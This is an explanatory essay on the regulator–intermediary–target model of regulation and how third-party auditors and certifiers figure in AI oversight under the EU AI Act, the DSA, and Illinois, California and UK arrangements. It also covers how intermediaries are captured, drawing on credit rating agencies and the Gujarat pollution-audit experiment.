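# The Regulator–Intermediary–Target Model and Third-Party AI Assurance

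## Regulation as a three-party relationship

The regulator–intermediary–target model, or RIT model, is a framework for studying regulation that works through third parties. Food importers, clothing factories and fisheries all deal with auditors and certifiers, who strongly influence whether the rules have any effect, although they did not write the rules and do not have to obey them. The European Union and several US states are now developing oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) that relies on similar bodies.

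*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) argues that the usual two-party model of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules and a target follows them (R → T), leaves out too much. It adds an intermediary between the two (R → I → T). According to the paper, regulators act through intermediaries because an intermediary has something the regulator lacks, or can supply it better or more cheaply. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has a limited number of inspectors for imported food, so it also relies on private auditors, and on other private bodies to vouch for those auditors.

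A regulator that uses an intermediary depends on an organisation with its own goals. An auditing firm may have no interest in food safety beyond its fee, while a campaigning charity may want stricter rules than the regulator does. The regulator therefore has to worry about both whether the target complies and whether the intermediary is willing and able to find out.

### The parties and their jobs

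A regulator (R) sets rules meant to change the behaviour of a target (T). The regulator can be a government agency or a private body such as the Marine Stewardship Council, whose standards for sustainable fishing are voluntary. In AI, the target is usually a developer or a company using AI. An intermediary (I) works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. Beneficiaries are the people the regulation is meant to protect.

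Almost anyone can fill these roles. Abbott and colleagues count even states as intermediaries when they promote other states' compliance with a mandate from the UN Security Council. An intermediary also doesn't need a contract. A regulator might make companies publish their emissions because it expects campaigners to read the figures and put pressure on the worst performers. The campaigners are then tacit intermediaries, even if they don't see themselves that way.

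Much of what intermediaries do is assurance, which means checking a claim about a system or organisation and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. Standard-setting means writing the criteria for these checks. An audit examines a system or organisation against the criteria, and it is a third-party audit if the auditor is separate from the organisation being audited. Certification is the formal statement that something meets the criteria. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from the former international association of accreditors, gives the standard definition as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Accreditation is a formal judgement that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do its work.

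### Where the model came from

Two of the three authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, had already spent some years on a related idea, orchestration. An orchestrator has a goal but little power to command. *Orchestration* (2015) deals with international organisations, which are often in that position. They enlist volunteers, support them with resources and ideas, and hope to reach the target through them. RIT generalises this model, which was written O-I-T, for orchestrator, intermediary and target.

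The rival was the principal-agent model, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, pays and monitors it, and can withdraw the authority. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) compared the two and found that each has a characteristic problem.

A principal has hard control, so it can pick the most capable agent and use a contract to keep it in line, but the agent may still slack. From the 1980s, many municipalities contracted out services such as water supply under contracts that specified the price, the quality and the upkeep of the pipes. Many suppliers still skimped on maintenance, and in the 1990s and 2000s many municipalities took the service back. An orchestrator has no such control, so it must look for an intermediary that already shares its aims, even if that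 intermediary is not very good at the job. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation worked through multi-ethnic, multilingual charities because those groups were the most willing to help. But that same willingness made all sides of the ethnic divide despise the charities, which could therefore achieve little.

The two problems are also connected, so a regulator that fixes one may make the other worse. In their later work *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argued that competent agents are hard to control because the principal needs what they contribute, and that tight control keeps agents from developing or using their competence.

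RIT adds the relationship between agent and target to the principal-agent model. Scholars who use the older model concentrate on the link between principal and agent, and tend to take the agent's hold over the target for granted. If a labour ministry hires inspectors, for example, a principal-agent analysis is about whether they work honestly for the ministry. It has much less to offer on whether factory owners let the inspectors see the real working conditions, or what happens when the owners pay for the inspections. Abbott and colleagues call the full relationship principal-agent-target (P-A-T), and their framework is meant to cover both P-A-T and orchestration.

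### What an intermediary brings

The Regulator–Intermediary–Target model sorts the useful things an intermediary may have into four capacities. Operational capacity is the ability to act in the field by delivering services, advising targets, visiting sites and sometimes enforcing rules. Access is an important part of it, since an intermediary can often reach targets that a distant regulator cannot. Expertise could count as a kind of operational capacity, but the model lists it separately. It covers knowledge of the rules and how to put them into practice, as well as knowledge of the targets, from their accounting procedures to local conditions.

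Independence is harder to define because it can mean independence from the target or from the regulator. A monitor needs to be independent of the target for its reports to be credible. A body that judges whether the rules work or are lawful needs independence from the regulator. Independence is also a matter of degree, since an auditor can be formally separate from the company it audits but still depend on that company for income.

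The last capacity is legitimacy, meaning that targets, beneficiaries or the wider public accept an intermediary's judgement more readily than the regulator's. An intermediary gains legitimacy by being expert, being independent and consulting a wider range of people than the regulator does.

All four depend on the task. A firm that audits financial accounts well may know nothing about fisheries, and a firm that is independent of one client may be heavily influenced by another. If a regulator finds no intermediary to use, it may have to create one, as the UN Environment Programme did when it helped set up the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes voluntary reporting standards.

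### What it does at each stage

Intermediaries mostly start work after the regulator has adopted a rule. Their first job is to interpret it, turning a general requirement into instructions that a particular firm can follow, by writing guides or collecting examples of good practice. The article's clearest hypothesis is that regulators will use intermediaries for interpretation more often where the rules are broad or ambiguous, or where they apply to very different kinds of target. A related job is helping targets comply, through training, technical advice or, for small firms and firms in poor countries, material support.

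Intermediaries then monitor compliance, using what political scientists call "police patrols", in which the monitor goes out and looks for violations, and "fire alarms", in which it waits for someone to complain. When they find a violation, they can enforce the standard even without legal power by publishing the failure or withdrawing a label that customers look for, which can make a voluntary standard quite hard to ignore.

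Finally, auditors' experience shapes the rules. Auditors learn which clauses people don't understand and which cannot be checked. The auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council have gained influence over its standards through this kind of knowledge.

Targets can complain to the regulator directly (R-I-T-R) or through the intermediary (R-I-T-I-R). The intermediary can filter out special pleading and shield the regulator from direct pressure, and the regulator may take a sensible complaint more seriously when an independent body passes it on. But the intermediary can also edit the message to suit itself, which is one of several ways the arrangement allows capture, the domination of one regulatory actor by another.

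### Chains and beneficiaries

Real systems usually have more than three parties. The most common extension is a chain in which a regulator relies on an accreditor, the accreditor checks auditors, and the auditors check targets. Abbott and colleagues admit that such a chain risks an infinite regress, because every checker, including the accreditor, needs someone to check it. Timothy Lytton, who applied the model to food safety, is more hopeful. He found that additional intermediaries can reduce the problems between a rule-maker and its first intermediary without reproducing them one level up. If he is right, the regress need not make the chain unworkable, though much depends on how the particular chain is designed.

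Intermediaries may also end up making rules. The Fair Labor Association, a labour-standards body, sends auditors into Chinese factories to check, among other things, freedom of association. Chinese authorities could treat a workers' association as political opposition, so applying the rule rigidly might endanger workers. The auditors have to decide whether and how to apply it, which makes them secondary regulators.

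The other big extension of the model adds beneficiaries. *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes* (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2017) treats them as a fourth category of actor and concludes, from private labour schemes, that it matters whether and how they take part. In one of its cases, the labour scheme Rugmark, workers and their families gradually became involved. Most of them cared more about good schools for their children than about some of the workplace rules, and the scheme began to do more about education. An auditor with a checklist would have been unlikely to suggest that change. Such changes may also be unusual, since *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?* (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2016) describes the channels for beneficiary participation as often weak, indirect or missing.

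### Fairtrade, step by step

The Fairtrade system has nearly all of these parts. Fairtrade International is the regulator, which writes the standards and decides which products, countries and types of organisation can take part. FLOCERT, a certification company in Bonn, is the intermediary. The targets are producers and traders, such as a cooperative of small farmers that wants to sell under the Fairtrade label.

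FLOCERT first has to make the standards checkable. According to *Fairtrade Assurance* (2025), the manual for its certification system, FLOCERT assesses applicants against both the standards and its own published compliance criteria. The cooperative fills in a questionnaire, signs a contract and pays a non-refundable application fee. If the application succeeds, it pays an initial certification fee and then an annual fee. The cooperative also gets help through induction training.

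The auditor then holds an opening meeting, checks compliance on site, interviews people and holds a closing meeting. FLOCERT evaluates the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certification cycle for producers lasts three years, with further audits during the cycle to confirm compliance and one at renewal. If an auditor finds a violation, the cooperative has to correct it. FLOCERT can also impose financial sanctions, suspend the certificate or withdraw it, sometimes barring the cooperative from reapplying for a period. The cooperative can appeal.

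Fairtrade International controls fairly tightly which applicants FLOCERT can accept. Its rules require audits of newcomers to include an on-site element, so FLOCERT has to turn applicants away where war or disease makes travel too risky. From April 2024, it closed the scheme to new producers of fresh bananas for an initial two years, with narrow exceptions, and FLOCERT had to treat other banana applications as out of scope.

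Information travels back up by both routes. FLOCERT gives Fairtrade International formal feedback from its audits, and Abbott and colleagues note that organisations of certified producers sit on Fairtrade International's board. The farmers are therefore both targets and part of the regulator, and they are also beneficiaries, since the scheme exists largely for their sake. Hired workers are beneficiaries in a more ordinary sense, and they can act as a fire alarm by reporting violations. FLOCERT's *Our Approach to Credibility* describes a WhatsApp channel for these reports and unannounced audits when allegations are concrete.

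FLOCERT is itself audited every year by DAkkS, the German national accreditation body, and Fairtrade International carries out its own oversight audits. According to FLOCERT's *Accreditation and Data Governance*, it has been accredited since 2007 under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard that sets requirements for the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify products (ISO, 2012). DAkkS's *Annex to the Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-14408-01-00* (2022) covers the standards for both producers and traders. Customers who can't resolve a complaint with FLOCERT can take it to DAkkS or Fairtrade International.

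The weak point in the design is that the organisations FLOCERT certifies pay its fees. FLOCERT says that it pays the auditors itself, whatever they find, and never sends the same auditor to an organisation more than three times in a row. It also says that a second person reviews audit results and an impartiality committee watches for commercial pressure. These safeguards are meant to protect the auditor's judgement, but FLOCERT's description of them does not show how often audits miss something.

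### What kind of theory this is

The RIT model is qualitative. In an early version, *Intermediaries in Regulatory Governance*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2015) called regulation a "three-party game", but the 2017 article has no payoffs or equilibrium. It classifies actors, lists what they can contribute and suggests hypotheses, such as the one about ambiguous rules. These hypotheses give the direction of an effect but not its size. A government therefore cannot use the model to calculate how many auditors it needs, or how much less reliable an audit becomes when the target pays for it.

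*Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017), the closing article of the journal volume that launched the model, defends the model's simplicity. Other contributors to the volume had added chains, networks and relationships that changed over time, which made the three original roles look rather bare. The article argues that the model is more complicated than principal-agent theory but "still much simpler than the world", and that it is valuable as a baseline for fuller analyses. This defence seems fair but limited. A baseline is useful if it makes people examine relationships they would otherwise have overlooked, such as the one between intermediary and target. But almost any arrangement can be described using the three roles, so a good fit is no evidence for the model. When roles overlap, as they do for Fairtrade's farmers, the article says that only close study of the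 case will show whether the overlap does harm.

Later scholars have mostly added detail to the model's account of intermediaries. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, thought that research had paid too much attention to monitors with a formal mandate, and suggested that informal roles may matter even more. In their account, an intermediary can be formal because a legitimate authority has endorsed it or because someone has written down how it should work. Both kinds of formality are matters of degree, but combining them gives four types of intermediary.

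| Type | Official endorsement | Written procedures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Yes | Yes | Auditors who inspect Chinese factories for the Fair Labor Association |
| Interpretive | Yes | Few | Large audit firms that advise governments on forced-labour rules |
| Alternative | No | Yes | FracFocus, a website for disclosing fracking chemicals |
| Emergent | No | Few | Workers and families who came to influence Rugmark |

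An intermediary can move from one type to another, as FracFocus did. It had strong ties to the oil and gas industry but looked much like a government website, and it appeared before most US states required companies to disclose the chemicals they pump underground. Of the 24 states that later regulated fracking disclosure, 22 endorsed FracFocus, despite serious limits on how well citizens could use its information. Brès and colleagues treat the case as capture through official recognition, because the industry had an intermediary ready before regulators had chosen one.

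## Who the intermediaries are in AI

Laws on AI use intermediaries in two main ways. Some require an intermediary to approve a product before a company can sell it. Others let the company sell first and have an auditor examine its conduct later. The European Union does both, under two different laws, while Illinois has chosen yearly audits. Britain requires neither and is trying to get companies to buy third-party checks voluntarily.

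### The AI Act's chain

The AI Act, the European Union's (2024) general law on AI, has a longer chain than Fairtrade's. At the top, EU lawmakers set broad requirements for high-risk systems. These systems, such as hiring software, are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For instance, a provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must run a quality management system, but the Act leaves much of the detail open.

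CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, fill in that detail. They are intermediaries mainly because they interpret the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Providers can ignore the standards, but they must then show compliance another way.

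The standards for the EU AI Act are late. The European Parliament research service's running timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May 2026, and its logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, is planned for publication in May 2027.

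Each EU member state has a notifying authority, which decides whether a testing or certification company is competent and independent enough to assess AI. The state can give the underlying assessment to its national accreditation body, so an organisation like DAkkS, which audits FLOCERT, could examine AI certifiers too. A company that passes becomes a notified body, but only for the kinds of system named in its designation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and sorts these kinds using codes for regulated products, biometric systems and the underlying technology.

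Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the provider applies to a notified body, which examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Without a certificate, the provider can't lawfully put the system on the EU market. The notified body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. National market surveillance authorities police systems already on sale and can act whether or not a notified body was involved.

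### Which systems need an outside check

Notified bodies do not assess most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Of the eight areas the annex covers, biometrics, which includes some face recognition, is the only one where the Act can require an outside assessment, and even there a provider that fully applies harmonised standards may assess itself instead. In the other seven, which include education, employment and law enforcement, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is both the target of the rules and the one checking compliance.

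According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should start small because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks here are different. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) argues that self-assessment and heavy reliance on standards risk shifting power to private actors, and calls for independent audits of high-risk systems. Such audits would address only part of this concern, since notified bodies are often private companies too. The Commission can move the seven areas to outside assessment without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

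For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, the provider instead follows the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added to it. This often means using a notified body that already knows the product, but the Omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use one. If the product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they may still do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

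Providers do not have to meet any of these high-risk requirements yet. The Omnibus moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after those dates, a provider can generally keep selling a type and model that was already on the market without new certification until it significantly changes the design.

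The delay also gives member states time to find notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes similar delays for medical devices. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies approved under product laws assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

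General-purpose models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, are outside this system of certificates. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly. Developers can follow a code of practice, under which those with the riskiest models are in many cases expected to bring in outside evaluators. However, the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026.

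### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit by an auditor they choose. The audit covers their duties under the law, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, it includes recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a report that sets out how it will follow them or why it won't. The service stays online in the meantime. The European Commission can use the audit in its own investigation, which may end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

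Darius's *Intermediary regulation in the EU Digital Services Act* counts trusted flaggers and researchers among the DSA's intermediaries, alongside auditors. Trusted flaggers are organisations that national regulators certify to report illegal content, and the researchers have a right to platform data. Neither group needs to be hired by a platform, so a regulator that doubts an audit has other sources of information.

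In *Two Paths to Delegation*, Medzini finds that intermediation is "hierarchical, mostly ex ante, and compliance-based" in the AI Act, and networked, ex post and information-based in the DSA. Under the AI Act, the state delegates authority to a notified body, which checks compliance before sale. Under the DSA, several kinds of intermediary gather information about a service already in use. The contrast seems right for the parts of the AI Act that use notified bodies, but it fits the seven self-assessed areas less well, because they have no intermediary between the authority and the provider.

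The two systems also overlap when an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one. In these cases, the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first point of entry for assessing the AI system. An auditor that a platform hired under the DSA may therefore produce some of the earliest evidence on the system, although the AI Office can still investigate for itself.

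Providers keep the legal responsibility for compliance, but Sierra (2026), in *Governance by and of Intermediaries in the European Regime of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the system's credibility depends heavily on notified bodies, while the arrangements for holding them to account are limited and fragmented. Sierra proposes to test three explanations for why the EU relies on these bodies, based on interests, institutions and ideas. The institutional explanation is appealing because the EU had used notified bodies for product safety for decades and could extend that existing system.

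Familiarity may also have benefits. In *Understanding Regulatory Intermediaries*, Medzini (2025) argues that intermediaries' knowledge of procedures and routines can make assurance more effective than it would be under a centralised state system. Medzini used documents, interviews and workshops to study medical devices, data-protection certification and the AI Act. Part of the evidence is intermediaries' own views of the strengths and weaknesses of third-party assurance, and although they know the work best, they also have an interest in keeping it.

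### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires them for large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on these frameworks.

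That section requires a developer to follow its published framework, so the developer writes many of the criteria for its own audit. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The section does not require the auditor to test a model. A developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework, although the law lists ten subjects that the framework must address.

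The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the public and the state may see less. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators apparently thought the state might sometimes obtain one, since the law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

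A bad report doesn't automatically take a model off the market, but it may give the attorney general grounds to sue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the publicity may matter more than the fine.

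California will approve AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, whereas Illinois requires audits but does not set up state approval of auditors in its audit provisions. California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 adds a more selective status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

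The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending or removing one. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that bear on its independence. Nobody needs an IVO's approval to develop or use AI in the state. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive.

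The bill was originally much stronger. In the first draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have set requirements for AI models, certified the models that met them and decertified those that didn't. In return, if a model injured someone while it was certified, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption when they replaced the organisations with IVOs under a proposed state commission. They later dropped the commission too and gave its job to the existing agency.

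These changes removed most of the law's incentive to hire an intermediary. They also removed the danger that a lenient certificate could make it harder for injured people to win in court. IVOs will now have to find customers who want an audit for other reasons. A few may come from Illinois, where developers need a competent auditor and an IVO could presumably apply for the work.

Some federal legislators want to combine the two approaches. Their "Great American AI Act" was still a discussion draft in July 2026. As DLA Piper describes it, the draft would require large frontier developers to retain an IVO for audits, and the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. Virginia has been more cautious. Its law requires state officials to study whether an IVO framework is feasible.

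### Britain's voluntary market

The British government has tried to build up the supply of intermediaries before deciding whether anyone should have to use them. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance, employed about 12,500 people in assurance and added just over £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in it. The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government removed obstacles to its growth.

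The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund. This is close to orchestration, since the government offers money and ideas without giving orders. Companies are most likely to buy assurance when their customers, investors or insurers ask for it. A developer with a dangerous product can decline if it faces no such pressure, so the size of the assurance market is a poor guide to how much risk it covers.

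In all of these arrangements, the company normally picks its own checker. The arrangements differ more in whether the company must have a checker and in what happens after a bad result.

| Arrangement | Regulator | Intermediary | Target | Compulsory? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU and national authorities | Notified body | Provider | For some biometric systems and products, from 2027–28 | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
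| DSA | Mainly the Commission | Audit firm | Very large platform or search engine | Yes, every year | Platform must respond; Commission may investigate and fine |
| Illinois | State legislature and attorney general | Auditor | Large frontier developer | Yes, every year from 2028 | Redacted report becomes public; attorney general may sue |
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | IVO | Any company that hires one | No | No set penalty; a court may consider the audit |
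| UK | Government, as promoter | Assurance firm | Any company that buys assurance | No | Depends on contracts and customers |

### Private regulators in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, would give intermediaries much more power. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice.

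Suppose a government sets a maximum crash rate for driverless cars. One private regulator might require particular sensors, while another might monitor driving data and intervene when a fleet starts to do badly. Each writes its own detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of a private regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. Competition is supposed to reward the regulator that finds the cheapest way to meet the target.

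In the model's terms, the private regulator is an intermediary for the government and a regulator for the company. Its role is much broader than that of an Illinois auditor, who checks compliance with requirements that the legislature and the developer have written. The first version of SB 813 was fairly close to this idea, since private organisations would have set requirements and certified models, but it offered developers legal protection for joining instead of requiring them to join.

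The main difficulty is measuring outcomes. Crashes are common enough for a government to notice that one private regulator is doing worse than another. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare, and perhaps unprecedented, so a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years. The government would then have to judge their methods directly, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for the catastrophic risks Illinois is trying to address.

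### Where the labels blur

Public regulators can also have two roles, because they sometimes do the intermediary's job themselves. Under the AI Act, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when a biometric system intended for police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment. The Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for pre-market assessments of systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party check.

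Researchers who apply the RIT model to AI have defined intermediaries even more broadly. *Increasing understanding about the role of regulatory intermediaries in regulation* (Tervo, Väyrynen and Iivari, 2024) reviews research from many disciplines and identifies fifteen roles for intermediaries. Intermediaries play five of these roles while lawmakers are still setting the agenda and negotiating, before there is any rule to interpret or enforce.

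In *If The Authorities Do Not Have Sufficient Resources* (2026), the same researchers, Tervo, Väyrynen and Iivari, then studied Finland's early steps to set up its national AI authorities. The paper treats these authorities, which most people would call regulators, as intermediaries because they stand between the EU's lawmakers and the companies that must comply. The researchers found that the authorities were themselves a source of uncertainty for those companies, and they recommend that regulators assess prospective intermediaries against the model's four capacities.

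A Finnish authority is an intermediary when it carries out EU law, and a regulator when it decides whether a company may act as a notified body. Calling it an intermediary is useful mainly because it prompts people to ask whether the agency has the staff and knowledge to do what the law assumes it will do. People often ask this about private auditors, but less often about public agencies.

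## How intermediaries are captured, and what payment and selection rules change

A captured auditor can be worse than no auditor, because people will trust a check that never really took place. In the RIT model, capture can happen between any of the three parties, not only when an industry controls its regulator.

### Four forms of capture

In the classic form of capture, a target wins over the regulator and gets rules that suit it. Intermediaries can make this harder because the target must also win over the auditor, and an outside monitor may expose both the target and a regulator that looks the other way. Companies sometimes respond by trying to reduce the intermediary's role. The Basel II accord of 2004, an international agreement on bank capital requirements, used outside credit ratings to measure the risk of banks' assets. Large international banks lobbied hard against relying on these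 ratings too much. As Kruck (2017) recounts in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, the accord ended up letting banks apply to use their own internal ratings instead, which left some of the targets measuring their own risk. The success of this lobbying doesn't prove that the banks dominated the regulators.

A target can also capture the intermediary. A target that chooses and pays its auditor can do this without a bribe, because it can hire a different auditor next time. Choosing whichever auditor or certifier is most likely to give a favourable result is called intermediary shopping. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of vehicle emissions tests, which found that car owners choose lenient inspectors when they can and are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. A target may also use a friendly intermediary to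 influence the regulator, for example by hiring supposedly independent experts who then recommend looser rules.

Intermediaries can capture regulators because they often know more about how the rules work in practice. Inspection firms, for instance, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it is cheaper and easier to do consistently, so they press regulators for rules that can be checked that way. A regulator that agrees gets more consistent audits but learns less about conditions at the sites. AI audits could easily develop the same problem, since it is much easier to confirm that a developer has a risk policy than that its model is safe.

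Finally, a regulator can capture its intermediary. Some control is useful, because it keeps auditors working towards the regulator's goals and may protect them from powerful companies. But a regulator can also use an intermediary to create an illusion of action. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had to file an audit report every year, but the pollution regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. The regulator hadn't designed the scheme for show, though, because a court had imposed it.

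### The intermediary that regulators couldn't drop

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, owe much of their power to the regulators who relied on them. US regulators began using ratings in the 1930s and began to depend on them in the 1970s, as financial markets grew more complex. With ratings, a regulator could require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets without judging the risk itself. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings.

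Kruck argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings strengthened the rating agencies by giving their ratings legal force and suggesting to investors that the ratings were reliable. It also protected the three largest agencies, which had about 95% of the world market, because new competitors lacked the same official recognition.

Credit rating agencies earned most of their income from the borrowers they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they were too responsive to these clients and greatly underestimated the risk of products built from mortgages. More competition might not have helped, because borrowers could have taken their business to whichever agency offered the best rating, putting pressure on every agency to be generous.

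The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required federal regulators to replace credit ratings in their rules within a year. By the end of 2016, regulators had effectively carried out only a minority of the act's requirements on rating agencies. They never developed their own substitute, and the Federal Reserve said that supervisors lacked the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions. Where regulators found an alternative, it was often the banks' internal ratings, which meant that the targets of regulation rated the assets themselves. A few people proposed a public rating agency, but critics objected to the cost and worried that a state-run body would lack political independence, which would be another way for a regulator to capture its intermediary.

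According to Kruck, an intermediary becomes harder to remove the more power it had at the start, the more authority it receives and the longer the regulator relies on it. Governments are still at an early stage with AI auditors, so they have time to keep some expertise of their own. California's SB 813, in GovBuddy's copy, also takes a small precaution against lending auditors too much credibility by requiring the state agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Customers may still give more weight to an auditor's official title than to the disclaimer.

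### When honesty pays

Suppose an AI auditor finds a serious problem at a large client. It can report the problem and risk losing the client, or leave it out and risk discovery. A simple condition, offered here as an illustration and not taken from the literature, is that honest reporting pays if:

p × L > q × V

In this condition, p is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L is what the auditor would then lose. q is the chance that the auditor loses the client over an adverse report, and V is the value of that client's future business.

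If V is $3 million and q is 0.5, an adverse report costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. With a 5% chance of discovery (p = 0.05), L must exceed $30 million for honesty to pay, which could be more than a small firm has to lose. Back-checks, in which another inspector repeats some of the auditor's tests, might raise p to 0.25, and L would then need to exceed only $6 million. Random assignment of auditors instead lowers q towards zero, because a client that can't choose its auditor can't punish it by leaving. Even a small expected penalty is then enough to make honesty pay.

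The economist Jean Tirole modelled a more general version of this problem in 1986, in which a supervisor can hide evidence about an agent from the principal they both work for. To prevent collusion, the principal has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay to keep the evidence hidden. A company can make that payment to its auditor by renewing the auditor's contract for the next year.

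The condition leaves out other important influences on auditors. Many are honest because they take their profession seriously, whatever the incentives. But a reputation for leniency may attract new clients, so a false report can earn an auditor more than one client's business. Inventing a test result also saves the cost of doing the test. An auditor with nothing to fear from its client may therefore still cheat if nobody checks its work.

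### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire and pay an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures their pollution. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify firms for false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

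Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a package of changes that lasted two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to back-check 20% of the auditors' readings.
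- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers carried out some back-checks there too, to see how honestly auditors normally reported. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

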